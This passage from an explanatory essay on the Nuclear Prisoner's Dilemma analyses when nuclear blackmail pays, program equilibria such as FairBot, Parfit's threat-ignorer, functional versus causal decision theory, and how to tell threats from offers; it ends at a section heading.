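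Without the button, the harshest punishment left for the last line is to defect. The Baron still has nothing to gain by changing. But the Countess can now get 1 instead of 0 by submitting a program that always defects. However the last line is rewritten, she can still do this, because her security level in the ordinary game is 1.

The credibility objection does not apply to these programs. Subgame perfection rules out threats that a player would not choose to carry out after a refusal, but here the players make their last choice when they submit their programs, which then run as written. This is a strong assumption, since the Baron cannot stop his program once he sees that the Countess has refused.

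The same method supports different outcomes. If both roles cooperate when the texts match, the result is (3, 3), and swapping the roles gives (0, 5). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any equilibrium in which players choose definite actions carries over to the program game. Each player submits a program that takes its equilibrium action and ignores the other's code. Two programs that always defect are therefore an equilibrium, and so are two that always press Nuke.

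The Baron and the Countess therefore cannot tell from equilibrium alone whether they will end in exploitation or mutual cooperation. Howard's metagames left the same ambiguity between (3, 3) and (1, 1), and the button widens the range of possible equilibrium outcomes. If the Countess expects the Baron to submit the exploitative program, her best reply is to submit the program paired with it in equilibrium. If he expects her to submit a program that always defects, his best reply gives him 1, and the threat is of no use to him. Each expectation is self-consistent. What the players do depends on which of them adapts to the other, and the folk theorem does not determine that.

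Programs that look for exact copies also have a practical weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a trivial difference, such as a comment in the code, is enough to make one such program defect against another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, thought the arrangement too fragile to be likely in practice. The Nuke button makes such a mismatch much more harmful. Two would-be cooperators whose texts differ by a comment fall from (3, 3) to (1, 1), while a Baron and Countess with the exploitative programs fall from (5, 0) to (−100, −100).

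Later designs examine what the other program does instead of how its code is written. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Other programs simulate their opponent. Two of these could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, which eventually ends the chain. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, simulation-based programs work even against opponents whose code is hard to interpret, but they can sustain far fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

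### Who gives in

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the threat works on a "naive counterparty". A *capitulator* is a player of this kind, who gives in whenever they believe a threat and giving in is the better reply. Such a player need not be stupid or badly informed. The Countess may understand the Baron's tactic perfectly and compare 0 with −100 correctly.

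The Baron gains nothing by threatening a *rock*, a player whose action doesn't depend on what the other player does. A program that always defects will still defect when threatened, so the Baron presses Nuke and both players get −100. A rock that always cooperates gives the Baron 5, but he could have got that by defecting without a threat. The threat helps only against players who would otherwise defect and who change their action because of it.

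A player can also escape a threat by never receiving it. Schelling observed that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he can't find, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he can't reach the family. Obstinacy and disbelief may also protect a player, but only if the threatener learns of them before committing to the threat. This is one reason some theorists would build players that visibly refuse threats from the start.

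### How many targets must give in

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong remarked that among perfect decision makers the Baron runs no risk, because the Countess will pay. Suppose instead that the Baron has to commit to one tactic before he knows whom he will meet. A share *q* of his possible targets are capitulators, and the rest are rocks that always defect.

Nuclear blackmail gets him 5 from each capitulator and −100 from each rock, so his average payoff is

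5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 105*q* − 100.

Copycat gets him 3 from each capitulator, since cooperating is their better reply to it, and 1 from each rock. His average is then

3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*.

The threat does better than copycat when 105*q* − 100 > 1 + 2*q*, or when *q* is above 101/103, about 98 per cent. If even one target in fifty refuses, the player making the threat would do better with copycat.

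The figure is lopsided because, as Slantchev observes more generally, the maker of a promise gives something up when it succeeds, while the maker of a threat does so when it fails. With Copycat, the Baron forgoes 2 points with every capitulator, because he settles for 3 when he could have extracted 5. Blackmail gets him those 2 points but loses him 101 with every rock, so he needs more than fifty capitulators for each rock to do better with Blackmail.

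The share of targets who must give in for the threat to be his best choice depends on what else he could do. The threat does better than always defecting, which gets him 1 point from everybody, if more than 101/105 of the targets give in, or about 96 per cent. If he can use the modified copycat and get nearly 13/3 from each target who gives in, threatening them instead gains him only about two-thirds of a point each. More than 303/305 of the targets, or about 99.3 per cent, must then give in for the threat to do better.

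For a Nuke that gives both players −*L*, the comparison with copycat becomes

5*q* − *L*(1 − *q*) > 3*q* + (1 − *q*),

which holds when *q* is greater than (*L* + 1)/(*L* + 3). The formula applies whenever *L* is greater than 0, since otherwise the Countess would not prefer being exploited. If Nuke costs each player 1, half the targets must give in. If it costs 10, the share is 85 per cent, and if it costs 1,000, it is 99.8 per cent. A more destructive button brings the Baron no more from those who give in, who still hand him 5, but it increases his loss from each refusal. With Armstrong's payoff of minus infinity, the smallest chance of meeting a rock would be enough to rule the threat out.

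The required share applies to the people he threatens, who may not be the whole population. A Baron who can read his target's code can threaten capitulators and use copycat on everyone else. But his reading has to be very accurate. Suppose half the population are capitulators and he recognises all of them, but also mistakes some rocks for capitulators. Threatening everyone he takes for a capitulator beats copycat only if he makes this mistake with fewer than 2 in 101 rocks.

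Accidents limit the threat in a similar way, even when every target gives in. Slantchev warns that an automatic system sensitive enough to detect a real attack will sometimes respond to an innocent event. Suppose the Baron's program mistakes cooperation for defection with probability *e*. Under nuclear blackmail, he averages 5 − 105*e*. Under copycat, the same mistake makes him defect against a cooperator, which raises his average to 3 + 2*e*. The threat is better only if *e* is below 2/107, or about 1.9 per cent.

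### Threatening a chance of Nuke

Schelling held that a person loses nothing by making a threat that succeeds, however large it is, so threatening prison for overtime parking would be merely superfluous. The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship* adds a qualification that matters to the Baron, which is that a strategist should use the smallest threat that works because threats can fail and accidents can happen. If no small threat is available, the strategist can reduce a large one by leaving it to chance whether it is carried out.

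Suppose, then, that the Baron commits himself to press Nuke with probability *r* if the Countess defects, and to defect the rest of the time. If she cooperates, he defects as before. Refusing now gives her an average of

1 × (1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 1 − 101*r*.

She prefers to give in when this average is below 0, so any *r* greater than 1/101 is enough, and a 1 per cent chance of Nuke is just above that. When she refuses, the Baron gets the same average as she does, so a smaller risk also reduces the harm her refusals do to him.

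| Chance that he presses Nuke if she defects | Average payoff to each if she refuses | Share of targets who must give in for the threat to beat copycat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | 34% |
| 5% | −4.05 | 72% |
| 10% | −9.10 | 83% |
| 50% | −49.50 | 96% |
| 100% | −100 | 98% |

So the 98 per cent threshold protects the Countess only if the Baron has to threaten certain destruction. A Baron who can threaten a 1 per cent risk of destruction profits even when almost two-thirds of his targets refuse, assuming that the rest still give in for a gain of 0.01. A larger risk gives his targets a clearer reason to comply, but it also increases his expected loss from each refusal.

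The smaller threat also needs much less commitment. After a refusal, running a 1 per cent risk lowers the Baron's average payoff by 1.01 points compared with defecting, so he will run it if the penalty for backing out is slightly higher than that. He needs a larger penalty, just over 2, to keep his promise under copycat. But the draw must set off the bomb automatically. If he could decide after seeing the result, he would face the original choice between 1 and −100, and he would not press.

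*Deterrence theory* is sceptical of such threats between states because they depend on the possibility that war could start without anyone choosing it. The usual example is the First World War, but the review cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found little evidence that events in July 1914 got out of control. His finding is a reason to doubt that governments can credibly leave a war to chance. That doubt applies less to a program, because the Countess can read both the line that draws the random number and the line that acts on it.

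## Why would a designer build a player that ignores threats?

The Baron gains by threatening to press Nuke only if the Countess would give in. A designer who writes her program or shapes her character can therefore influence whether he threatens her at all. Yudkowsky argued that the designer should leave out the capacity to give in. Parfit had reached much the same conclusion about people in 1984, but he thought that someone who followed his advice could still end up acting irrationally.

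### The rock argument

In *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, Yudkowsky compares the Countess with a rock that defects whatever the Baron does. A Baron who knows he is facing the rock would gain nothing by threatening it, so he defects without pressing the button, and the rock gets 1. A player who gives in to the threat gets 0.

A player can behave like a rock by always defecting, which takes one line of code and no information about its opponent. A player who is doing worse than a rock can therefore easily fix this by doing what the rock does. Yudkowsky concluded that, with one exception, a rational player should always do at least as well for itself as a rock. The capitulator does one point worse.

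The Baron gains nothing from pressing Nuke, so he threatens to press it only because he predicts that the Countess will respond by cooperating. If he predicts that she will defect regardless, he has no reason to threaten her. Her designer can change his prediction by building her to ignore threats, but only if the Baron learns how she would respond before he commits himself.

The Baron must also be willing to adapt to her. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* doubted this, because the threatener and the target both have to decide whether their strategies should depend on the other's. The anonymous poster who quoted Yudkowsky went further and proposed occasionally nuking a rock to keep other victims obedient.

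### Why the player should still respond to offers

A designer who only wanted to avoid threats could build a rock that always defects, but it would miss every chance of mutual cooperation. If the Baron is willing to play copycat, for example, the rock gets 1, while a player who responds to his offer gets 3.

Yudkowsky treated offers and threats differently because responding to them moves the Countess's payoff in opposite directions from the default of (1, 1). If the Baron foresees that she will not respond to his plan, he has no use for either an offer or a threat, and they both defect. Responding to copycat raises her payoff from 1 to 3, while responding to nuclear blackmail lowers it from 1 to 0. The designer therefore wants her to be able to respond to copycat but not to nuclear blackmail.

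A designer can separate these capacities because the Baron's decision to threaten her depends only on how she would respond to the threat. Learning that she would accept a fair bargain gives him no reason to threaten her, though it may give him a reason to offer her less. If she accepts every offer that beats the default, he can play the modified copycat, which leaves her an average of 1.02, slightly more than a rock would get.

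Yudkowsky makes an exception for an opponent who wants to punish particular decision procedures and will accept a worse outcome for himself to do so. Suppose the Baron presses Nuke against every program that searches for proofs, but never against a rock. Such a program will do worse than a rock whatever action it chooses, because the Baron is punishing the way it decides.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* makes a similar distinction using Newcomb's problem. The predictor, Omega, responds only to which boxes you will take, not to how you decide. If it rewarded only people who picked the first option in alphabetical order, and punished people who made the same choice for other reasons, the contest would be rigged, and losing it would be poor evidence that someone chooses badly.

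### Three designs compared

The table compares the capitulator and the rock with another possible design for the Countess, the threat-ignorer. A threat-ignorer cooperates with players who will cooperate in return, and otherwise acts as though nobody had threatened her, which here means defecting.

Each design meets three kinds of Baron. One always plays copycat. The selective Baron uses nuclear blackmail (the tactic from *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*) against players who will yield and copycat against everyone else. The indiscriminate Baron uses nuclear blackmail against everyone.

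| Countess's design | Copycat | Selective Baron | Indiscriminate Baron |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capitulator** | (3, 3) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| **Rock that always defects** | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−100, −100) |
| **Threat-ignorer** | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (−100, −100) |

The threat-ignorer never does worse than the rock, and she scores 2 points more against the copycat and the selective Baron. Compared with the capitulator, she scores the same against the copycat, 3 points more against the selective Baron and 100 fewer against the indiscriminate Baron. Whether the threat-ignorer or the capitulator is the better design therefore depends on which opponents the player is likely to meet.

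Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of copycats, selective Barons and indiscriminate Barons. The average payoffs to the three designs are:

- capitulator: 3*a*
- rock: *a* + *b* − 100*c*
- threat-ignorer: 3*a* + 3*b* − 100*c*

The threat-ignorer beats the capitulator when 3*b* is greater than 100*c*, so selective Barons must outnumber indiscriminate ones by more than 33 to 1. If 60 per cent of Barons are copycats, 39 per cent selective and 1 per cent indiscriminate, the threat-ignorer averages 1.97, the capitulator 1.80 and the rock −0.01. If the indiscriminate share rises to 2 per cent and the selective share falls to 38 per cent, the threat-ignorer's average drops to 0.94, while the capitulator still averages 1.80.

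The rock does better than the capitulator only when *b* is greater than 2*a* + 100*c*. Even with no indiscriminate Barons, this requires more than two selective Barons for every copycat. Where most people make honest offers, the capitulator gains more by accepting them than she loses to blackmail. The rock argument is therefore a much better case for the threat-ignorer than for an actual rock.

The last column also shows that a player can do at least as well as a rock and still do badly. Against an indiscriminate Baron, the threat-ignorer and the rock both get −100.

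The selective Baron may also make mistakes. Suppose he recognises every capitulator, but mistakes a threat-ignorer for one with probability *m*. When he does, he threatens her, she defects and he presses Nuke. Her average payoff against him is

3 × (1 − *m*) − 100*m* = 3 − 103*m*.

A capitulator gets 0 from him, so ignoring threats is the better design if *m* is less than 3/103, or about 2.9 per cent. For a rock, which gets only 1 when he reads it correctly, the limit is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. Even the chance of mutual cooperation justifies only a small risk of misreading, so a designer who wants the Countess to refuse threats has to make the refusal easy to see.

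### How proofs can make cooperation safe

The threat-ignorer cooperates with players who will cooperate in return, so she needs to know what the other player will do. If that player is also waiting to find out what she will do, the two could wait forever. Tennenholtz's program avoids this, but only by limiting its cooperation to exact copies of itself.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs whose cooperation is *robust*, meaning that it does not require the programs to be identical. They also wanted each program to be *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Their method uses provability logic, which studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

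The simplest such program is FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof about the other's search. It seems that neither search could ever get started.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, removes the difficulty. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The system can prove this "if" statement from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

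The argument depends only on what the programs do. According to Arbital, the two FairBots can use different proof systems. FairBot also can't be exploited as long as its proof system never proves anything false, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

FairBot could do better against a program that always cooperates. It cooperates and gets 3, when defecting would get it 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. Before cooperating, PrudentBot must also find a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this check, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5. It still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

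If the Countess uses FairBot in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, her program already ignores threats and reciprocates cooperation. Suppose the Baron submits a program that plays nuclear blackmail. It never cooperates, so FairBot cannot find a proof that it will. FairBot defects, and the Baron's program presses Nuke. If the Baron reads her code first, he can work out that the threat would get him −100, while submitting his own FairBot would get him 3.

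Being unexploitable protects the Countess less in this game than in the ordinary one, where a player who never cooperates with a defector always gets at least 1. With the button, the same rule still prevents (5, 0), but she can still end up at (−100, −100).

The method also requires proof of what the other player will do, which people rarely have. A Countess who is 95 per cent sure that the Baron will cooperate has not proved it. Arbital acknowledges that its theory still lacks a formal treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma for players who are uncertain about each other.

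### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Parfit asked what it would be best for people to be like if they were all *transparent*, meaning unable to deceive one another. He also assumed that they are never *self-denying*, so they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves.

In this world, someone would benefit from becoming a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who always carries out threats, and telling everyone about it. Everyone else would believe the threats and give in, because they are never self-denying. Parfit's answer is to become a *threat-ignorer*, someone who ignores threats even when she knows that doing so will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, because he would then have to carry out the threat and suffer for it.

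Parfit tested this advice on a case he called "My Slavery", in which one of two people on a desert island uses a bomb to make the other work for him. The victim cannot escape by killing the owner, because the bomb will explode unless the owner regularly dials a secret number. But the owner has not threatened to punish the victim for a change of character, so the victim can end the slavery by becoming a transparent threat-ignorer. The owner might still make a new threat, but this would clearly be worse for him, and Parfit thought the risk small compared with a nearly certain escape.

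In the sequel, "How I End My Slavery", the owner, unluckily for both of them, briefly forgets that the victim has changed. He demands a coconut the victim has just picked, repeating his usual threat to blow up the island. The victim refuses. The owner is still a threat-fulfiller, so he sets off the bomb.

Parfit concluded that it was rational for the victim to become a threat-ignorer. But he thought it was irrational for the victim to refuse the coconut, because the victim knew that refusing would be "disastrous for me and better for no one". He described the victim as "rationally irrational". He therefore rejected the principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe an act is rational, then the act is rational.

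Another of his examples, which he named after Schelling, makes this distinction easier to accept. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all whether or not he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad. He begs the robber to shoot the children and to keep torturing him. Threats can't influence him in this state, so the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was rational, but it would be odd to call everything the man said and did under its influence rational too.

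The Countess has a good reason to become a threat-ignorer, because doing so raises her payoff against a selective Baron from 0 to 3. But if he threatens her by mistake, she has a good reason to give in, because refusing lowers her payoff from 0 to −100. If she knows that she will reconsider when threatened, and the Baron can see this, she is still a capitulator and he will threaten her.

Parfit suggested that people in the Countess's position might have to change their beliefs about rationality as well as their habits. If she can refuse only by believing that refusing is rational, then she has a self-interested reason to acquire that belief, even though Parfit considered it false. He did not think this counted against the theory that people should pursue their own interests, since a theory can be true even when believing it is harmful.

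Parfit also considered what would happen if everyone changed. Becoming trustworthy can make everyone better off, because people who can rely on each other's promises can make new bargains. But Parfit thought that becoming both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer could be better for each person whatever the others did, yet worse for everyone if they all did it. The choice of character would then have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. People would have nothing to gain by threatening one another, but a careless threat could still end in disaster.

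Parfit therefore recommended becoming a trustworthy threat-ignorer. This closely matches the third design in the table, which accepts mutual cooperation but cannot be blackmailed. However, ignoring threats disadvantages people who depend on them for defense. Parfit observed that a weak person might deter a strong one with a weapon that could destroy them both, but would lose this protection if the strong person became a threat-ignorer.

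The assumption of transparency matters a great deal. In real life, a person might try to prove that she ignores threats by ignoring a minor one and accepting a small loss. Parfit pointed out that someone who only wanted the reputation would also have reason to accept that loss, so accepting it is weak evidence of what she would do when much more was at stake. He remarked that a threat-fulfiller should welcome infallible lie detectors, and the same is true of anyone who wants to be known for ignoring threats.

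### Choosing a policy and following it

Parfit judged the decision to become a threat-ignorer separately from the decision to refuse the coconut. Mintoff, in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation*, states the standard behind this approach. If you are free to do something, you rationally ought to do it if and only if its expected value for you is higher than that of any alternative. Mintoff applies this to Hobbes's state of nature, which he treats as a Prisoner's Dilemma. By that standard, each person rationally ought to keep the right to use force, even though the resulting "balance of terror" is worse for everyone than the peace they could have had by giving it up.

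The philosopher David Gauthier rejected this way of separating decisions. In *Morals by Agreement*, he argued that people should choose the disposition or plan they can expect to serve them best, and that acting on it is then rational. On this view, if the Countess was right to adopt a policy of refusing threats, she can be right to follow it when a threat arrives.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took a similar approach in 2017 with *functional decision theory*. Under its main rival, *causal decision theory*, you consider what would happen if you chose each option. Under functional decision theory, you consider what would happen if the theory recommended each option to anyone in your situation. The difference matters when someone else has predicted your choice, because a different recommendation would have led to a different prediction.

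Suppose a selective Baron has just threatened the Countess. Causal decision theory takes the threat as given. She can get 0 by cooperating or −100 by defecting, so she cooperates. Functional decision theory also takes into account how the Baron would have treated her if it recommended something else. If it recommends giving in, he will threaten her and she will get 0. If it recommends refusing, he will usually play copycat, and her average will be 3 − 103*m*, where *m* is the chance that he misreads her. As long as *m* is below 2.9 per cent, she should refuse, even on the rare occasion when he has misread her and is about to press Nuke. Her designer made the same calculation, but she makes it herself after hearing the threat.

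Arbital calls a family of theories that work this way *logical decision theory*, and argues that they explain promise-keeping as well as refusal. In one of its examples, also from Parfit, a selfish driver who can detect lies finds you dying in the desert. He will take you to town only if you will pay him $1,000 when you arrive. Once you are in town, you gain nothing by paying. If you decide one act at a time, you will refuse to pay, and the driver will foresee this and leave you in the desert. If you choose the best policy and follow it, you will pay him and live.

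Arbital also argues that causal decision theory leads people to work against themselves. Before Omega makes its prediction in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay $10 to hire a gunman who will shoot anyone who takes both boxes. Once Omega has left, the same person would pay another $10 to send the gunman away. Someone who follows the best policy from the start doesn't need the gunman. A causal decision theorist can reply that both payments are sensible, because only the first can affect Omega's prediction.

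A player who follows the best policy may still make threats. Arbital describes a Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma in which a causal decision theorist moves first and a logical decision theorist moves second. The second player predicts that the first will give in, so it chooses nuclear blackmail and gets a payoff of 5. The same reasoning that leads players to refuse threats can also lead them to threaten anyone who would yield. Parfit feared that this combination could leave everyone worse off.

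The theory also does not yet guarantee that its followers will refuse to give in. Arbital imagines a cleverer opponent who examines how the Countess chooses her policy, and presses Nuke unless she chooses to cooperate unconditionally. Of all her possible policies, only unconditional cooperation avoids −100, so the formula recommends it. Arbital says that she should refuse, at least often enough that the blackmailer has nothing to gain, but describes how to derive this result in general as an open problem.

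The same gap appeared in the discussion of *The Blackmail Equation*. One commenter, who had taken part in the workshop behind the post, thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Another replied that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably did so. FairBot does not fill the gap, because it ignores threats by following a fixed rule from its designers rather than one it derived from its own payoffs.

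### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argued that functional decision theory gives bad advice to people who are already being blackmailed. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You are certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing will not protect you in future.

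Schwarz thought you should obviously pay the blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because someone who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz replied that this is irrelevant, because you are being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admitted that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises.

The $1 payment makes the example vivid, but it also makes refusal harder to justify as a policy. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay. Refusing is better only if he targets fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. If he makes mistakes more often than this, refusing costs more than $1 on average, and someone who chooses the best policy will pay too. Schwarz therefore disagrees with functional decision theory only when the blackmailer is extremely reliable.

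Schwarz also questioned the claim that people who follow functional decision theory do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who follow causal decision theory do much better, because they pay and avoid ruin. If you also count how often people are blackmailed, those known to refuse may do better. Schwarz accepted that this second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but he did not think it settles what the agent should do once someone has blackmailed it. He added that even the engineer's choice depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish agents that use functional decision theory.

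In January 2019, a commenter replied that the comparison should account for how likely each situation is. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, someone who would refuse will never be blackmailed. If he makes only a few, refusing leads to ruin much less often than it prevents blackmail. The commenter also made the same exception as Yudkowsky, arguing that an opponent who punishes people for their decision theory is no evidence against that theory, because no theory can protect its users from such treatment.

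Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better, on average across a population, than selfish followers of causal decision theory. He preferred to compare how well the theories do across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but acknowledged that he could not prove this test was better.

In 2020, a reader brought another reply to Schwarz's attention, which was that the person facing the blackmail might not be real. The blackmailer may be imagining or simulating how you would respond, to decide whether to blackmail you. If you refuse in the simulation, the real blackmail never happens. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. The reader's point is stronger when the players are programs. If the Baron predicts the Countess by running her code, the copy he runs receives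 the same information as the original, and its refusal stops him from threatening her.

Some of Schwarz's other objections concern functional decision theory itself. The theory evaluates an act by supposing that it recommends that act to everyone, so it can count effects that have nothing to do with your own character. Schwarz imagined a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father used the theory to decide whether to have children. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. Since he would rather exist in misery than not at all, the theory recommends that he have children. Schwarz also pointed out that applying the theory requires working out what would follow if a mathematical function gave a different output, and that Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to do this.

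He also suggested that designers change what the agent cares about. A person who follows causal decision theory, but is so proud that she would rather face ruin than submit, will refuse to give in to blackmail. Blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. For the Countess to refuse nuclear blackmail in this way, giving in would have to feel more than 100 points worse to her than it does now, so that she would rather take −100. Her pride must not stop her from accepting a fair offer, so this design, like the threat-ignorer, works only if she can tell a threat from an offer.

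Parfit, Schwarz and the supporters of functional decision theory could all agree that it can be sensible to build a Countess who refuses. They disagree about whether refusing is still rational after the Baron has threatened her. For a program that runs exactly as written, this disagreement doesn't affect what happens, because the designer has already made the last decision. It matters for a person who can reconsider, because a Baron who expects her to change her mind has a reason to threaten her.

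### Why the design may not stay common

Ignoring threats helps a player only if others would otherwise have made them. Parfit noted that merely becoming a threat-ignorer cannot make you better off than you would be if nobody carried out threats. It can only stop you from becoming worse off when somebody does. In the table, the capitulator and the threat-ignorer both get 3 from a copycat, so if every Baron plays copycat, a designer has no reason to prefer one to the other.

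Suppose designers copy whichever players have done best. While nobody makes threats, threat-ignorers do no better than capitulators, so capitulators may spread by chance. If the Barons cannot tell the two apart, capitulators can become very common before threatening them is worthwhile, because nuclear blackmail beats copycat only when more than about 98 per cent of targets will give in. If the Barons can read their opponents' code, threatening even the first capitulator is worthwhile, since a Baron gets 5 from her instead of 3, and refusing threats becomes an advantage again.

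A few indiscriminate Barons can put threat-ignorers at a disadvantage. If one Baron in a thousand threatens everyone and the rest play copycat, a capitulator averages 2.997 points per game and a threat-ignorer 2.897. Designers who copy the most successful players will then gradually abandon the threat-ignorer. Keeping it would mean losing a tenth of a point per game to guard against selective Barons, which is worthwhile only if more than about one Baron in thirty is selective.

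## How can a player tell a threat from an offer or a warning?

A player who ignores threats must first be able to recognise them. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed to "respond to offers, not to threats". This was almost certainly Yudkowsky, because he refers to his own remarks at the workshop and suggests that Armstrong has misunderstood a point, and someone replying further down calls him "Eliezer".

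The rule is hard to apply because threats and other conditional plans can sound alike. "I shall defect unless you cooperate" and "I shall press Nuke unless you cooperate" both combine a demand with a penalty for refusal. The Countess's designer therefore needs to give her a test for any plan she hears. In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Armstrong (2013) wanted a definition that would let a player resist blackmail and still negotiate.

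### Three tests on four plans

Under *Parfit's test*, the Baron's plan is a threat if carrying out the penalty would hurt him as well as the Countess, and a warning if it would hurt only her.

Under the *baseline test*, the plan is a threat if refusing would leave the player worse off than she would be under the default.

For the *purpose test*, she considers why the Baron has the plan. The plan is a threat if he would drop it on learning that it could not influence her. Yudkowsky reasoned this way in the discussion under Armstrong's post. He wrote that a blackmailer who would suffer from publishing some letters "would not bother" if his victim ignored such threats.

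An offer is also meant to influence someone, so a player has to apply the purpose test to the penalty alone. A Baron who plays copycat promises to cooperate only because he hopes this will change what she does. If she were going to defect regardless, he would drop the promise but still defect.

The table applies the tests to four plans, with mutual defection as the default.

| Baron's plan | Parfit's test | Baseline test | Purpose test |
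|---|---|---|---|
| "I defect unless you cooperate" | Warning: after she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating | No threat: refusing leaves her with 1 | No threat: he would defect against a defector anyway |
| The randomised plan that leaves her just above 1 | Warning, for the same reason | No threat: she gets 1 by refusing and 1.02 by accepting | No threat, for the same reason |
| "I press Nuke unless you cooperate" | Threat: he gets −100 instead of 1 | Threat: refusing leaves her with −100 | Threat: he gains nothing by pressing unless it influences her |
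| A fixed habit of pressing Nuke | Neither: he demands nothing | Depends on whether the default includes the habit | No threat if he would press anyway |

The Baron can also combine a threat with an offer by saying he will cooperate if she does and press Nuke if she doesn't. She can ignore the threat and still accept the offer. If she treats him as though he would only defect in response to her defection, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates because of the offer.

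The fixed habit is the hardest of the four. If the Baron always presses Nuke, the Countess gets −100 whatever she does, so the label makes no difference to her. But suppose he offers to suspend the habit if she will cooperate while he defects. She then gets 0 by agreeing and −100 by refusing, the same two payoffs she faces under nuclear blackmail.

Under the purpose test, the answer depends on why he has the habit. If he would press Nuke even when nobody would ever give him anything to stop, he is offering her an improvement from −100 to 0. If he took up the habit because he expected people to give him something for dropping it, he is threatening her. *Notes to Coercion*, part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a milder case in which Smith watches television, Jones strongly disapproves, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee. This is coercive under an account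 that the notes link to Gorr (1986). Under the purpose test, it is an ordinary offer if Smith watches because he enjoys it.

### Which default counts

The baseline test is only as good as the default it uses. Robert Nozick's article *Coercion* (1969) started the modern debate on this point. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Coercion*, explains that Nozick distinguished two possible defaults, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. Both usually give the same result. For example, a robber's victim would normally not be shot for keeping his money, and he also has a right not to be.

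In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day the owner says that he will not beat him tomorrow if he performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat or own the slave at all. When these baselines differ, Nozick chose the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

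The same rule can select the normal course of events instead. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20 but now also demands that the addict perform a disagreeable task. We may suppose that the supplier morally should not sell him drugs at all. Nozick compared the proposal with the usual sale and suggested that it was a threat.

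A moral baseline can mislead the Countess. Suppose she thinks that a decent Baron would cooperate whatever she did. She would then see even the copycat policy, "I defect unless you cooperate", as a threat, because refusing leaves her with 1 when she believes she is entitled to 5. If she ignores it and defects, she gets 1 instead of the 3 she would have got by cooperating.

Using the normal course of events as the baseline also has a weakness. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives an objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is making them a poorer offer, not a threat. Similarly, if a Baron known for playing copycat switched to the randomised plan, the Countess could fairly complain about the new terms, but he would not have threatened to leave her with less than 1.

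Richard Kennaway replied to Armstrong that people were making this too difficult, because the default is the state of affairs before the negotiation began, which everyone involved knows. A blackmailer removes his victim's option of carrying on as before, while a shopkeeper leaves that option open and adds another. Armstrong answered that people with a long history of dealings often disagree about where they started. "Pay your taxes, and the police will protect you from criminals" sounds like an offer, while "pay your taxes, and the police won't smash up your shop" sounds like a threat. He argued that the difference lies in the assumed starting point.

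*Notes to Coercion* reports that the philosopher Alan Wertheimer accepted several baselines and chose among them according to what was at issue. This helps the Countess, who wants to know which plans she will attract by responding to them. Her baseline should be what the Baron would have done had he known that she would not respond, which applies the question behind the purpose test to finding the baseline. In the slave's case, complying encourages further beatings only if the owner beats him so that he can offer relief in return for compliance. The owner wrongs the slave either way, which matters for blame and for whether the slave has really consented, but the slave can't use that to predict what complying will lead to.

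### A mortgage, a boulder and a messenger

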